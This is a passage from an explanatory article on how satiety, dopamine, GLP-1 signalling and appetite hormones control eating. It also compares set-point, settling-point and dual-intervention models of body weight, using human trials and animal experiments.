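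In the 1981 study, 32 students tasted eight foods, including chicken, chocolate and bread, and rated them from +2 (very pleasant) to −2 (very unpleasant). Each student then ate one of the foods until satisfied and rated all eight again. Two minutes after the meal, the eaten food's rating had fallen by an average of 0.97 points, and the other foods' ratings by 0.27. If the smaller figure represents a general loss of appetite, about 70 percent of the eaten food's decline was specific to that food. The gap was still large after 20 minutes. The one exception was roast beef, which students liked about as much after eating it as before.

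This effect is called sensory-specific satiety. Barbara Rolls now considers "satiation" more accurate, because the effect helps to end a meal.

A second experiment tested whether the ratings predicted how much people ate. Twenty-four students had a lunch of either sausages or cheese on crackers, and then an unexpected second course. Those who received the same food again ate 1,394 kilojoules (about 330 kilocalories), while those who received the other food ate 2,937 (about 700). The more a student's liking for a food had fallen, the less of it they ate in the second course. Eating sausages also made chicken less appealing, but tended to make sweet foods slightly more appealing.

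Later experiments support the emphasis on sensory qualities. In *Sensory-specific satiety is affected more by volume than by energy content*, 36 women drank milk-based drinks that differed in volume and calories. Doubling the volume without adding calories made the drink less pleasant afterwards, but doubling the calories without adding volume had no further effect. Edmund Rolls (2004) explains in *Smell, Taste, Texture, and Temperature Multimodal Representations in the Brain* that people can even lose interest in the smell of a food by chewing it without swallowing.

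Attention also affects sensory-specific satiation. Rogers, Drumgoole and colleagues (2021), in *An analysis of sensory-specific satiation*, gave 70 people a breakfast of either a cream cheese bagel or a chocolate chip brioche. Distracting them during the meal almost eliminated the effect. Tired taste receptors therefore can't explain it, and the researchers suggest that it depends partly on people remembering what they have eaten.

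Sensory-specific satiety may have been useful in evolution because it encourages a varied diet, which provides more nutrients. It also makes overeating easier when many foods are available. Barbara Rolls's group found that rats offered chow, crackers, cookies and chocolate together ate more than rats offered chow with just one of the others, and the difference lasted all seven weeks of the study. *Savoring Satiety* calls the evidence inconclusive on whether people with obesity have weaker sensory-specific satiety.

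### Same taste, lower value

After people eat their fill of a food, it tastes almost as intense as before but much less pleasant. Recordings from monkeys suggest why. Edmund Rolls and his colleagues fed monkeys glucose solution, 50 millilitres at a time, until they refused it. Cells in the NTS and the primary taste cortex still responded to glucose as strongly as before. Cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eyes, stopped responding to glucose but still responded to blackcurrant juice.

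The monkey's brain therefore seems to represent a taste's identity separately from its value, which would let an animal recognise and learn about food when it isn't hungry. Rats may be different. Berridge cites evidence that a dose of glucose can change how their sweet-sensitive taste cells respond.

### Wanting and liking

People who say that food has become less pleasant may mean only that they no longer want to eat it. Researchers therefore distinguish wanting, the motivation to get and eat a food, from liking, the pleasure of tasting it.

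Berridge measured liking in rats from their facial and body movements. A rat sticks out its tongue and licks its paws when researchers put sugar solution in its mouth, and gapes and shakes its head when they put in bitter quinine. The rat doesn't have to look for food or choose to eat it to produce these reactions, but researchers can't tell from them whether it consciously feels pleasure.

In the first of Berridge's experiments, 23 rats tasted two strengths of sugar solution, a bittersweet mixture and water. Some tests followed a fast, and others followed a one-hour meal of baby cereal or an infusion of sweetened milk into the stomach. Both the meal and the infusion reduced the rats' positive reactions to all three sweet tastes, but neither increased their negative reactions, even to the bittersweet mixture. Satiety apparently made the tastes less pleasant but not disgusting.

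This seems to contradict Cabanac's finding that sweetness becomes unpleasant. Cabanac and a colleague had also reported more negative reactions in rats after glucose infusions. But they counted liquid dripping from the mouth as a negative reaction, and Berridge points out that liquid may drip because the animal has stopped swallowing. A large, fast infusion might also make a rat feel ill. People may have trouble telling a loss of pleasure from an increase in displeasure, or the rating scales may not have let them report the difference.

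Hunger can also increase wanting without increasing liking. A 24-hour fast makes rats eat more, but it did not increase positive reactions to taste in Berridge's rats. After 48 hours without food, they reacted more positively to the bittersweet mixture but not to plain sugar solution, possibly because they already liked it as much as they could. Berridge also cites experiments in which depleting the brain's dopamine made rats much less inclined to eat without reducing their positive reactions to taste.

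Edmund Rolls argues in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* that wanting and liking normally go together, because hunger itself makes food more rewarding. The evidence from satiety fits this view fairly well. Rogers and colleagues found that both liking and the desire to eat fell more for the breakfast people had eaten than for one they had not. Desire fell further than liking, which suggests an additional loss of wanting. However, the researchers calculated wanting as the difference between the two ratings, and people may not reliably distinguish liking from desire.

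### Does a full animal still work for food?

Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal works less for a food after eating its fill of that food. In a typical experiment, researchers train a hungry rat to press one lever for pellets and another for sugar solution. They let it eat as many pellets as it wants, then return it to the levers but deliver no food. If the rat presses the pellet lever less, it must be acting on what it already expects pellets to be worth, because it gets no pellets during the test that could teach it they are now less rewarding.

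Satiety devalues a food temporarily, whereas making an animal ill after it eats the food can devalue it almost permanently. *Sex-biased effects of outcome devaluation by sensory-specific satiety on Pavlovian-conditioned behavior* used satiety to devalue sugar in rats that had learned that a tone signalled it. After drinking as much sugar solution as they wanted, the rats responded less to the tone. Drinking maltodextrin, another carbohydrate, had only a slight effect.

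Dopamine signals change quickly too. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, 14 rats learned that a cue predicted food. The researchers then presented the cue without food, before and after a 30-minute meal, and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a forebrain area involved in motivation. The cue released less dopamine after the meal.

A negative result in a devaluation test doesn't prove that the rat still wants the food, because after very long training it may keep pressing the lever out of habit.

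### How leptin, ghrelin and GLP-1 reach dopamine neurons

Most of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens comes from neurons in the ventral tegmental area (VTA), in the midbrain. Hormones that carry information about food and fat can change the activity of these neurons.

Leptin reduces dopamine signalling from the ventral tegmental area (VTA). *Examining Weight Suppression, Leptin Levels, Glucagon-Like Peptide 1 Response, and Reward-Related Constructs* describes experiments in which animals had to work harder for each successive piece of food. Animals with fewer leptin receptors in the VTA worked harder before giving up. Reducing the receptors in the hypothalamus, or in a group of dopamine neurons next to the VTA, did not have this effect. Leptin therefore seems to limit motivation for food partly through the VTA.

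Brain scans suggest that leptin also changes the response to food in people. In 2007 Sadaf Farooqi and colleagues showed pictures of food to two patients born without leptin, before and after seven days of leptin treatment. Before treatment, activity in the nucleus accumbens correlated with how much the patients liked the pictured foods, even when they had just eaten. After treatment, it did so only when they had fasted. A week is too short for much weight loss, so the hormone itself probably caused the change. But the study had only two patients, and the scans measured blood flow, which does not show whether dopamine was involved.

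Ghrelin has the opposite effect. *The neurobiology of overeating* (Stuber, Schwitzgebel and Lüscher, 2025) reports that it makes VTA dopamine neurons more active. *The gut and heart's role in reward processing* (Arinel and Abdelaal, 2025) reports that rodents given ghrelin work harder for high-fat pellets whether or not they need the calories, and that blocking the ghrelin receptor stops the extra effort. Ghrelin also acts on AgRP neurons, so its effect on the VTA may not explain all of that effort.

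GLP-1 reduces the excitatory input to VTA dopamine neurons. It can also change food reward by acting in the brainstem. *Altered eating experience during GLP-1 receptor agonist therapy* (Du, Yang and Chen, 2026) describes an experiment that activated GLP-1 receptors in the NTS. The animals worked less for sugar and, when they had a choice, cut down mainly on tasty food. They moved around as much as usual and showed no signs of nausea. The GLP-1 that naturally activates these receptors probably comes from the brainstem's GCG cells rather than from the gut.

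### Dopamine keeps a mouse drinking

Sweet food activates dopamine neurons, yet rodents usually eat less when researchers artificially activate the same neurons. Earlier experiments had activated the neurons whether or not the animal was eating. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Hedonic eating is controlled by dopamine neurons that oppose GLP-1R satiety*, suspected that this timing explained why the animals ate less.

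Researchers gave mice a spout that delivered Ensure, a sweet nutritional drink. Most of the mice had unlimited chow in their home cages, so they were drinking for pleasure rather than from need. For two hours, the spout alternated every two minutes between full-strength Ensure and Ensure diluted to 20 percent. Mice drank full-strength Ensure in longer bouts but did not start significantly more of them. Adding bitter quinine to full-strength Ensure shortened the bouts, so taste could change bout length even when the calories stayed the same.

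Fibre photometry showed that VTA dopamine neurons became active just before a mouse began to lick, peaked when the first drops arrived and stayed active for the whole licking bout. The total response increased with bout length, and the increase was steeper when the drink was tastier. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens followed a similar pattern.

The response also depended on the mouse's internal state. Mice that had lost 15 percent of their weight through food restriction responded more strongly to the diluted drink. An injection that made mice ill weakened the response to full-strength Ensure. The response declined modestly over two hours of drinking, probably because the mice were becoming full.

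Zhu and colleagues then used light to raise dopamine activity each time a mouse licked the diluted drink, to roughly the level that full-strength Ensure would produce. The mice drank in longer bouts but did not start more of them, and the difference in length appeared after about three seconds. The same amount of light had no effect when it was not timed to the licking. Inhibiting the dopamine neurons during licking shortened the bouts.

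| Change | Dopamine activity while drinking | Length of bouts | Number of bouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastier drink, alternating with a diluted one | Higher | Longer | No clear change |
| Light activates the neurons at each lick | Higher | Longer | No clear change |
| Light inhibits the neurons at each lick | Lower | Shorter | No clear change |
| First day of semaglutide | Lower | Shorter | Fewer |

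Dopamine is not necessary for every drinking bout. When full-strength and diluted Ensure alternated, dopamine activity fell below its starting level while mice drank the diluted version, yet they still drank it in short bouts. When mice received the two drinks on separate days, their bouts were about equally long, even though full-strength Ensure produced more dopamine activity. Bout length therefore depends partly on what else the mouse has recently tasted.

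These results are compatible with Zimmerman and Knight's view that dopamine does not end hunger. A fall in dopamine activity makes a mouse more likely to stop licking, but the mouse can return to the spout a minute later.

Information about hunger may reach the dopamine neurons through cells around the locus coeruleus. These cells are downstream of AgRP neurons, and some become less active when a mouse eats tasty food. They mainly excite VTA cells that inhibit dopamine neurons, so a drop in their activity allows dopamine activity to rise. When Zhu and colleagues stimulated the fibres from these cells to the VTA, dopamine activity fell within a second and the mice drank in shorter bouts.

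### Semaglutide's effect on reward wears off in mice

The GLP-1 drug semaglutide lowers dopamine activity at first. Zhu and colleagues gave mice a daily dose, starting low and increasing it. On the first day, before they had lost weight, the mice drank less full-strength Ensure and their dopamine neurons responded less to it. Over the next few days both measures returned to their earlier levels, even as the dose rose and the mice lost weight.

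Dopamine contributed to both the fall in drinking after semaglutide and its later recovery. Raising dopamine activity with light on the first day made drinking bouts longer again. Inhibiting the dopamine neurons on days four to six, after drinking had recovered, made the bouts shorter. But semaglutide also reduced the number of bouts on the first day, which changing dopamine activity during licking did not do, so the drug must also reduce eating in other ways.

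Zhu and colleagues suggest that weight loss makes tasty food more rewarding, which counteracts semaglutide. This fits the stronger dopamine response in mice that had lost weight through food restriction. The mice given semaglutide might instead have become tolerant to it, although the rising dose makes this less likely. Giving mice semaglutide while keeping their weight constant would help distinguish the two explanations.

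Krupa (2025), in *Curbing the appetites and restoring the capacity for satisfaction*, discusses an experiment that found the opposite effect on dopamine. Mice on semaglutide had less appetite but showed more VTA dopamine activity as they collected sugar. Zhu and colleagues note that an earlier study with a similar result used a dose 20 times higher than theirs. The methods also differed, since a cue signaled the sugar, while Zhu's mice could drink whenever they liked. Still, an animal can eat less on semaglutide without a fall in dopamine activity.

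Semaglutide can also shift preferences between foods. In *Semaglutide reduces alcohol intake and relapse-like drinking in male and female rats*, mice on semaglutide ate less peanut butter or Nutella over four hours but more chow, and took in fewer calories overall. A general feeling of fullness would not explain why they ate more chow.

People on GLP-1 drugs sometimes say that food tastes different or tempts them less. Du and colleagues find no consistent evidence that the drugs impair basic taste. They think the evidence better fits a change in how much people value food, and especially in how much they want it. But people respond very differently, and nausea alone can make food less appealing.

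### GLP-1 pills and the amygdala

Newer GLP-1 pills such as orforglipron contain much smaller molecules than semaglutide. In 2026 Ali Güler's laboratory at the University of Virginia reported in *Nature* that these drugs can also act on a reward circuit deep in the brain. The US National Institutes of Health describes the work in *Oral small-molecule GLP-1 drugs penetrate deep into the brain to suppress cravings* (2026).

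In one study, researchers edited mice's GLP-1 receptors to make them more like the human version, then gave the mice orforglipron or a similar drug, danuglipron. Both drugs activated cells in the central amygdala, a region involved in emotion and desire. Further experiments showed that activating this region reduced dopamine release while mice ate for pleasure.

Gungul (2026) traced the circuit in *A Central Amygdala GLP-1R Circuit Gates Mesolimbic Dopamine and Hedonic Feeding*, a doctoral thesis from the same laboratory. GCG neurons in the NTS connect to central amygdala cells with GLP-1 receptors, and these cells connect to VTA dopamine neurons. Activating the circuit reduced how much tasty food mice ate but did not affect eating driven by need. Removing the GLP-1 receptor from the central amygdala made GLP-1 drugs less effective at reducing eating for pleasure.

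In the University of Virginia's *UVA Study Reveals How New Weight-Loss Drugs Reshape the Brain*, Güler says the drugs act on "the system that makes you want the cake". The receptor experiment supports this in mice, but the drugs still had some effect without the receptor, so they don't act only through the central amygdala. These experiments also don't show whether the effect would fade as the animals lost weight, as semaglutide's did in Zhu's mice.

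The same circuit might also make food less rewarding during an ordinary meal. GCG neurons respond to stomach stretch, so they could reduce dopamine release as the stomach fills. Recording all three groups of cells during a meal would show whether they do.

### Why people eat dessert on a full stomach

POMC neurons in the hypothalamus mostly reduce eating, but they can also make a full animal eat sugar. In *Thalamic opioids from POMC satiety neurons switch on sugar appetite*, Minère, Wilhelms and colleagues (2025) found that these neurons act through opioid receptors on the paraventricular thalamus, a region near the centre of the brain. Sugar strongly activated this pathway, especially in mice that were already full. When the researchers inhibited the pathway, full mice ate less of a high-sugar diet.

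POMC neurons release the opioid beta-endorphin along with the messengers that reduce eating. Max Planck Neuroscience, the researchers' institute, reports in *Dessert stomach emerges in the brain* that normal or fatty food did not activate this opioid pathway in the same way. Sugar triggered the response even in mice that had never eaten it before, so the mice did not have to learn the response. Blocking the pathway made no difference to hungry mice, which presumably had other reasons to eat.

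The researchers also scanned the brains of volunteers who received sugar solution through a tube, and the corresponding region responded. In humans, this region has many opioid receptors close to POMC neurons. The scans did not show that opioids made anyone eat, so the evidence that this pathway drives dessert eating comes from mice.

Sensory-specific satiety is a broader explanation. After a savoury main course, a sweet dish has lost less of its value than the savoury food has, and its taste may keep dopamine activity high enough to prolong eating. This also explains the appeal of desserts without much sugar, and why students who had filled up on sausages still ate plenty of cheese on crackers. The opioid pathway could give sugar an extra advantage over other foods.

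Researchers could separate the two effects by blocking the opioid pathway in mice that are full of chow and offering them either sugar or an unfamiliar savoury food. If the pathway is specific to sugar, the mice should eat less sugar but the usual amount of savoury food.

### Does reward fall to zero once needs are met?

Edmund Rolls writes that feeding an animal to satiety reduces the reward value of food to zero. His recordings in monkeys support this for the food eaten, but the evidence supports only a partial fall for food in general. The monkeys went from accepting glucose eagerly to actively refusing it, but their orbitofrontal cells still responded to blackcurrant juice.

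Monkeys' choices suggest that a reward usually loses value gradually. *Studying neural responses for multi-component economic choices in human and non-human primates* measured how much of one reward a monkey would give up to gain a unit of another. As the monkey became more sated on one reward than on the other, it gave up less and less of the second to get the first. Orbitofrontal cells' responses to the options weakened at the same time.

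The amount eaten also matters. In a second experiment, Berridge infused milk or sugar solution into rats' mouths until they repeatedly refused it. They took about 30 millilitres in under half an hour, which he compares to a person drinking seven litres. Positive reactions to milk then fell sharply whichever liquid the rat had drunk, while positive reactions to sugar fell further after sugar than after milk. Extreme fullness can therefore greatly reduce the appeal of foods an animal has not just eaten, but few ordinary meals leave an animal nearly this full.

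Mammals may keep eating after they have met their bodies' needs. The students in the 1981 study had eaten as much lunch as they wanted, yet they ate another 330 kilocalories of the same food when given a second plate. Some may have eaten it out of politeness, or because the researchers seemed to expect it. Social pressure can't explain why Zhu's mice, which had unlimited chow at home, kept returning to the spout for Ensure.

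## Does the body defend a set point for weight?

An animal that keeps eating tasty food after meeting its needs should keep getting heavier unless something compensates. Yet most adults' weight changes slowly. Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues (2011), in *Set points, settling points and some alternative models*, estimate that an average 45-year-old man in western Europe uses 5,180 megajoules of energy a year and gains about half a kilogram. To gain that much, he needs to eat only 0.27 percent more energy than he uses.

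Stable weight is weak evidence of a control system, although many researchers conclude from such figures that the body must control its weight very precisely. Levitsky and colleagues disagree with them and describe a model in which food intake and energy expenditure both vary at random from day to day, and expenditure also rises and falls with body weight. Weight stays fairly constant in this model even though nothing adjusts appetite. Researchers learn more from what happens when something pushes weight up or down.

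### A target for body fat

In 1953 Kennedy, who studied animals that overate after damage to the hypothalamus, proposed that fat releases a signal into the blood and that the brain compares this signal with a target value, the set point. In his model, a signal above the set point makes the animal eat less and use more energy until it has lost the extra fat, and a signal below it has the opposite effect. Leptin, discovered four decades later, looked like the signal Kennedy had predicted.

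*Metabolic and appetitive regulation of adipocyte mass during treatment of obesity*, a 2025 paper that argues for a set point, compares it to the body's control of blood sugar and blood pressure. It describes the set point as a narrow healthy range rather than a single number. On this view, the body should resist both weight gain and weight loss, so a person becomes obese only if the defence fails, for example through leptin resistance, or if the range itself shifts.

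Nobody has found where the brain stores a set point for weight, or established what the brain measures against it. *Body weight regulation models in humans* (Fernández-Verdejo, Ravussin and Galgani, 2025) lists body fat, lean tissue and stored carbohydrate among the candidates. Leptin is an imperfect measure of fat because it also responds to recent eating. Speakman and colleagues compare this to a thermostat whose sensor someone keeps splashing with hot and cold water.

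### A lake with no target

In the settling point model, body fat stabilizes without a target. Speakman and colleagues compare body fat to a lake that fills with rain and drains faster as it gets deeper. If more rain falls, the lake rises until the outflow matches the rain again, although nothing measures the depth. Similarly, an animal that eats more gains fat until its energy expenditure matches its intake, because a heavier body has more tissue to maintain and takes more energy to move.

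Hall, Heymsfield and colleagues (2012), in *Energy balance and its components*, provide a rule of thumb that makes this easy to calculate. For an average overweight person, each kilogram gained raises expenditure by about 100 kilojoules (24 kilocalories) a day. Suppose someone whose weight is steady starts eating 500 kilojoules (about 120 kilocalories) more every day. If Δ*I* is the rise in intake and ε is the extra expenditure per kilogram, the eventual weight gain is

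Δ*W* = Δ*I* / ε = 500 / 100 = 5 kilograms

At first the person has a surplus of 500 kilojoules a day. After gaining 2.5 kilograms, they burn 250 kilojoules more a day, so the surplus has halved and they gain weight more slowly. At 5 kilograms the surplus is gone. Hall and colleagues estimate that half of such a weight change takes nearly a year, and 95 percent takes about three years.

If the person goes back to their old diet, they slowly return to their old weight. This happens without the body comparing its weight with a target, although it looks as if the body is defending the old weight.

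The older rule that every 3,500 extra kilocalories add a pound leaves out the rise in expenditure. It would predict a gain of more than 5 kilograms every year without end, and Hall and colleagues recommend abandoning it. Under their rule, the earlier calculation that eating 11 kilocalories too many a day adds a pound in a year is true only if the person keeps eating more to stay 11 kilocalories ahead of their rising expenditure. A fixed increase of 11 kilocalories a day would add about a pound in total.

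### Two limits with a wide gap between them

David Levitsky and John Speakman developed a third model, with two "intervention points" instead of one target. Speakman and Elmquist (2022), in *Obesity*, explain that an animal below the lower point becomes hungrier and uses less energy, while an animal above the upper point becomes less hungry and uses more. Weight in the "zone of indifference" between the two points depends mainly on food, habits and surroundings. The points can move independently, so the zone may be much wider in some people than in others.

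This would explain why Americans typically gain 0.3 to 0.5 kilograms over the winter holidays and don't lose it afterwards. It also means leptin resistance isn't needed to explain obesity, since leptin would mainly keep weight from falling below the lower point.

The models make different predictions:

| Change | Set point | Settling point | Dual intervention points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diet ends | Appetite stays above normal until the lost fat returns | The person eats their usual amount and slowly regains the weight | Appetite is above normal only if weight fell below the lower point |
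| Forced overfeeding ends | Appetite stays below normal until the extra fat is gone | The person eats their usual amount and slowly loses the weight | Appetite is below normal only if weight rose above the upper point |
| Food becomes more plentiful for good | Weight barely changes unless the defence fails or the target moves | Weight rises to a new level | Weight rises, but no further than each person's upper point |

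### Appetite pushes back harder than metabolism

In 1995 Rudolph Leibel and colleagues measured people's energy expenditure after they had gained or lost 10 percent of their weight. Expenditure rose after weight gain and fell after weight loss by more than the changes in their bodies could explain. A purely passive settling point does not predict this extra change, which is called metabolic adaptation. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues note that it is also a problem for the dual intervention model, because people with obesity show it when they lose weight, even though they should be far above their lower point.

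Appetite seems to respond to weight loss much more strongly than energy expenditure does. Hall (2023), in *Physiology of the Weight Loss Plateau after Calorie Restriction, GLP-1 Receptor Agonism*, estimates that expenditure falls by about 25 kilocalories a day for each kilogram lost, including metabolic adaptation, while appetite rises by about 95.

The appetite figure comes from people taking SGLT2 inhibitors, diabetes drugs that make the body lose glucose in urine. They do not notice losing these calories, yet they lose less weight than the calorie loss would predict, apparently because they eat more. This is good evidence for active control, since the extra eating can't be a reaction to feeling deprived. However, Hall's group inferred the extra eating from weight changes rather than measuring it directly.

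Suppose someone makes a constant effort to eat less, worth *P* kilocalories a day. If appetite rises by *k* kilocalories for each kilogram lost, the eventual weight loss is

Δ*W* = *P* / (*k* + ε)

With an effort worth 500 kilocalories a day and no change in appetite, the person would lose 500 / 25 = 20 kilograms. With Hall's figure for appetite, they would lose only 500 / (95 + 25), or about 4 kilograms. This increase in appetite helps explain why diets stop working within a year. According to Hall and colleagues, someone who kept eating the smaller amount would go on losing weight for several years, so the slower metabolism that people often blame would not account for such an early plateau.

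The equation also makes the set point and settling point models harder to tell apart. It describes a weight that appetite strongly defends, but the brain does not need to store a target to do this. If appetite simply fell as leptin rose, weight would settle where intake equals expenditure. Some researchers call this a settling point too. Hall and colleagues concluded that the two models overlap and that they could not choose between them from the data.

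Chow and Hall (2008) found in *The Dynamics of Human Body Weight Change* that a person's body on a fixed diet might have only one steady state or infinitely many, and that existing data could not show which.

### Hunger after weight loss

In 2011 Priya Sumithran and colleagues reported that, a year after people had lost weight on a diet, their appetite hormones had not returned to their original levels. Leptin was still lower, as expected, because the participants still had less fat than before. But they also felt hungrier than before the diet, which a passive settling point would not predict.

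Other trials have not found this increase in hunger. In an experiment cited by Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues, people ate as much as they liked of a diet low in ultra-processed food. They lost about 2 percent of their weight in two weeks with no apparent change in appetite. Some of dieters' hunger may therefore come from knowing that they are dieting.

In the Minnesota Experiment, which Ancel Keys and colleagues published in 1950, volunteers of normal weight lost a quarter of their body weight on a very low-calorie diet. When the restriction ended, they regained weight so quickly that they must have been eating more than they had before the diet. A later analysis found that those who had lost more fat overate more, although their psychological response to the restriction mattered about as much.

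This result is strong evidence against a purely passive settling point. It does not distinguish between the other two models, because people who start at a normal weight and lose a quarter of it would probably fall below any lower limit.

### What happens after overfeeding

Overfeeding experiments show that the body can also resist weight gain. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues describe a 1995 study in which volunteers overate for six weeks and then ate freely. Over the next six weeks, they lost an average of 55 percent of the weight they had gained. If weight changed only passively, with half of the change taking about a year, they would have lost about 8 percent of the gain. Some of the loss was probably water and food in the gut, but this is unlikely to account for the difference.

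Animals can respond even more strongly. *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain* describes two rhesus monkeys that ate nothing for up to 35 days after researchers overfed them. Rodents also eat less after forced overfeeding until their weight returns to normal.

These results fit a set point well, but dual intervention points can also explain them if the overfed people and animals had passed their upper points. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues suggest that most people now live close to their upper points because food is so plentiful. In a study from Edinburgh in the 1950s, lean people gained less weight than people with obesity from a similar surplus of food, while later studies in the United States and Britain found similar gains in both groups. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues suggest that only lean people were near their upper points in the 1950s, though they call this speculative.

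A weakness of the model is that nobody can yet measure a person's upper point independently, so researchers can place it wherever it fits the results of an overfeeding study.

### Obesity within a few decades

The share of adults worldwide with obesity rose from 4.6 percent in 1980 to 14.0 percent in 2019, too quickly for genetic change to explain. The settling point model offers the simplest explanation. When food becomes cheaper and more tempting, or people move less, they gain weight until the energy they expend matches the energy they eat. *Quantification of the effect of energy imbalance on bodyweight* (2011) estimates that Americans were eating about 900 kilojoules more a day to sustain the weight they had gained during the obesity epidemic. By the rule of 100 kilojoules a day per kilogram, this would support about 9 extra kilograms.

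A fixed set point is hard to reconcile with this rise, so its supporters must argue either that the body fails to defend the set point or that the set point moves. Speakman and colleagues object that people's weight also varies with social class, marriage and television watching, and that a target that changed with all of these would not really be "set". A movable target is not a contradiction, because a thermostat still regulates temperature after someone changes its setting. But unless researchers know what moves the target and by how much, they can't use the model to predict anyone's weight.

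The settling point model, by contrast, explains why average weight rises but not why people in the same surroundings differ so much, even though genes account for much of this variation. Among Pima people, body mass index ranges from about 16 to 36 in a remote part of Mexico and from about 16 to 70 in the United States, where food is more plentiful. Dual intervention points would produce this pattern if people have similar lower points but very different upper ones. A settling point could also produce it if some people's appetites respond more strongly to plentiful food.

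### Stopping semaglutide and tirzepatide

People who take GLP-1 drugs weigh less for as long as they stay on them, and most regain much of the lost weight when they stop. *Do Patients Receiving GLP-1 Receptor Agonists for Weight Loss Require Structured Dietetic Care?* gives results from two trials. In an extension of the STEP 1 trial, people lost 17.3 percent of their weight in 68 weeks on semaglutide, then regained 11.6 percentage points in the year after stopping. In SURMOUNT-4, people lost 20.9 percent in 36 weeks on tirzepatide, a drug that activates the receptors for both GLP-1 and GIP. Those who then switched to a placebo gained 14.0 percent of their new weight over the next year, leaving them about 10 percent below their starting weight. Those who stayed on tirzepatide lost another 5.5 percent.

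*Weight regain after cessation of medication for weight management* (West, Scragg and colleagues, 2026) combined 37 studies of weight-loss drugs. After stopping semaglutide or tirzepatide, people regained an average of 0.8 kilograms a month, a rate that would return them to their original weight in about a year and a half. People who stopped weight-loss drugs regained 0.3 kilograms a month more than people who ended diet and exercise programmes, regardless of how much they had lost.

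*Weight Regain Trajectories After Discontinuation of Semaglutide or Tirzepatide* (Kow, Thiruchelvam and colleagues, 2026) estimated a slightly faster regain of about 1 kilogram a month, with all the lost weight regained in 15 months. All six of its studies came from the review by West and colleagues, so the two estimates are not independent.

None of those six studies followed people for more than a year after they stopped, so the full return to baseline is a projection. Kow and colleagues assumed that people regain weight at a constant rate, which put the average person only 2.9 kilograms below their starting weight after a year. Participants were still roughly 6 kilograms below in the STEP 1 extension and 10 kilograms below in SURMOUNT-4. The constant rate may therefore overstate later regain, although the estimate's uncertainty range included the STEP 1 result.

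People also vary in how much weight they regain. *Weight regain following discontinuation of glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists in adults*, a meta-analysis from September 2026, reports that most people who stopped tirzepatide in SURMOUNT-4 regained at least a quarter of the weight they had lost, but some regained less. *Weight Regain After Discontinuation of GLP-1 and GIP/GLP-1 Receptor Agonists*, a review from October 2026, states that regain does not mean an immediate return to the original weight.

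Weight regain after stopping these drugs does not prove that the body defends a set point, because all three models can explain it. Under the settling point model, people who went back to eating as they had before treatment would passively regain about half of the lost weight in a year. Participants regained about half in SURMOUNT-4 and about two-thirds in the STEP 1 extension. Under the dual intervention model, people with obesity could drift back up through the zone of indifference without the body actively defending a set point.

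Hall's estimate for appetite actually predicts a faster return than the trials found. In a simple version of Hall's model, the time constant for weight change is

τ = ρ / (*k* + ε)

where ρ is the energy in a kilogram of body weight. Taking ρ as about 7,700 kilocalories, τ is 7,700 / (95 + 25), or 64 days, so nearly all the lost weight should return within a year. The participants may have consciously limited their eating, or appetite may respond less strongly to each kilogram after a large loss. The weight that the body defends might also have fallen.

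*Weight Reduction with GLP-1 Agonists and Paths for Discontinuation* raises this last possibility because regain in the STEP 1 extension seemed to slow while people were still 5.6 percent below their starting weight. But regain would also slow if people were gradually returning to their old weight, so only longer follow-up can show where it stops.

Hall's model suggests that while people take the drugs, their appetite rises only about half as much for each kilogram lost as it otherwise would. This would explain why they keep losing weight for up to two years, while dieters usually stop losing it within one.

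### Lean and heavy people after the same fast

The clearest way to distinguish a set point from two intervention points is to compare how people of very different weights respond to a loss of energy. With a set point, lean people and people with obesity should respond similarly. With two intervention points, naturally thin people should respond sooner or more strongly, because they are closer to the lower one.

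Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues propose testing this with a fast of one or two days, followed by free access to food. The food would have to be bland. In a 2024 study, people who could choose from 40 items in vending machines ate as much after a day of normal eating as after a day of fasting, apparently because the tempting food hid any effect of hunger.

There is already some evidence for the dual intervention model. After a 22-hour fast, leptin falls by a larger percentage in lean people than in people with obesity. This shows that the signal differs, but not that lean people then eat more to make up for the fast, which the proposed experiment would measure. The groups would also be difficult to match, since heavier people use more energy during the same fast and lean people lose relatively more lean tissue.

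### Why losing weight meets more resistance than gaining it

Dieters often become hungry after losing a few kilograms, while many people gain weight for decades without noticing resistance. This is partly because leptin acts mainly as a starvation signal. *The dual hypothesis of homeostatic body weight regulation* suggests that a different mechanism resists weight gain, possibly one that senses the load on the body.

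The difference between the body's responses to weight loss and weight gain may be smaller than it looks. Leibel's measurements suggest that metabolic adaptation was, if anything, larger after gain than after loss, although the study did not formally compare the two. But Hall and colleagues found little evidence that overfeeding raises resting expenditure beyond the effects of a larger body and the cost of building new tissue. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues say that nobody has properly tested whether the responses are unequal.

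Even if the body resisted weight loss and weight gain equally strongly, plentiful food would make the two defences look unequal. Tempting food adds to the increased appetite that follows weight loss, but counteracts any fall in appetite after weight gain. The speed of weight gain may also matter, because volunteers in overfeeding experiments gain in weeks what most people gain over years.

### Famine, illness and predators

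The best-known evolutionary explanation, James Neel's "thrifty gene" hypothesis, proposes that people who stored more fat were more likely to survive famines and pass on their genes. Speakman and Elmquist reject it. They argue that severe famines became common only after people started farming, and even then happened about once every 150 years. Most deaths were among young children and older adults, and there is no evidence that the survivors had been fatter. They also question why most people did not inherit obesity genes if those genes were so useful.

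These objections mainly concern who dies in a famine. Fat could also have affected who had children, because women with very little body fat stop menstruating. A milder food shortage might then favour fatter women even if it killed nobody.

Speakman and Elmquist cite reproduction as one reason for a lower limit on fat. Another is illness, which can stop people eating for days or weeks even when food is plentiful. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, men carry enough fat to live without food for about three weeks and women for about six, which should be enough for most illnesses. Some people with severe obesity have survived medically supervised fasts of up to 382 days, so neither illness nor ordinary food shortages can explain why anyone stores that much fat.

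Speakman and Elmquist think predators once set the upper limit on body weight, because a fat animal is slower and has to spend more time looking for food. When early humans became better at avoiding predators, mutations that raised the limit no longer did much harm and could spread by chance, in some families more than others. This "drifty gene" hypothesis would explain why only some people become obese when food is plentiful.

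Andrew Higginson and colleagues built a model in which the upper and lower limits move together as the risks of starvation and predation change. If they are right, a drop in predation would not have raised only the upper limit. Speakman and Elmquist attribute this result to the model's assumptions. They also cite evidence that wild and laboratory animals store less fat when the risk of predation is higher. That evidence supports a link between predators and body fat in other species, but it cannot show that predators ever limited fat in human ancestors.

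## What does a drive need in order to turn itself off?

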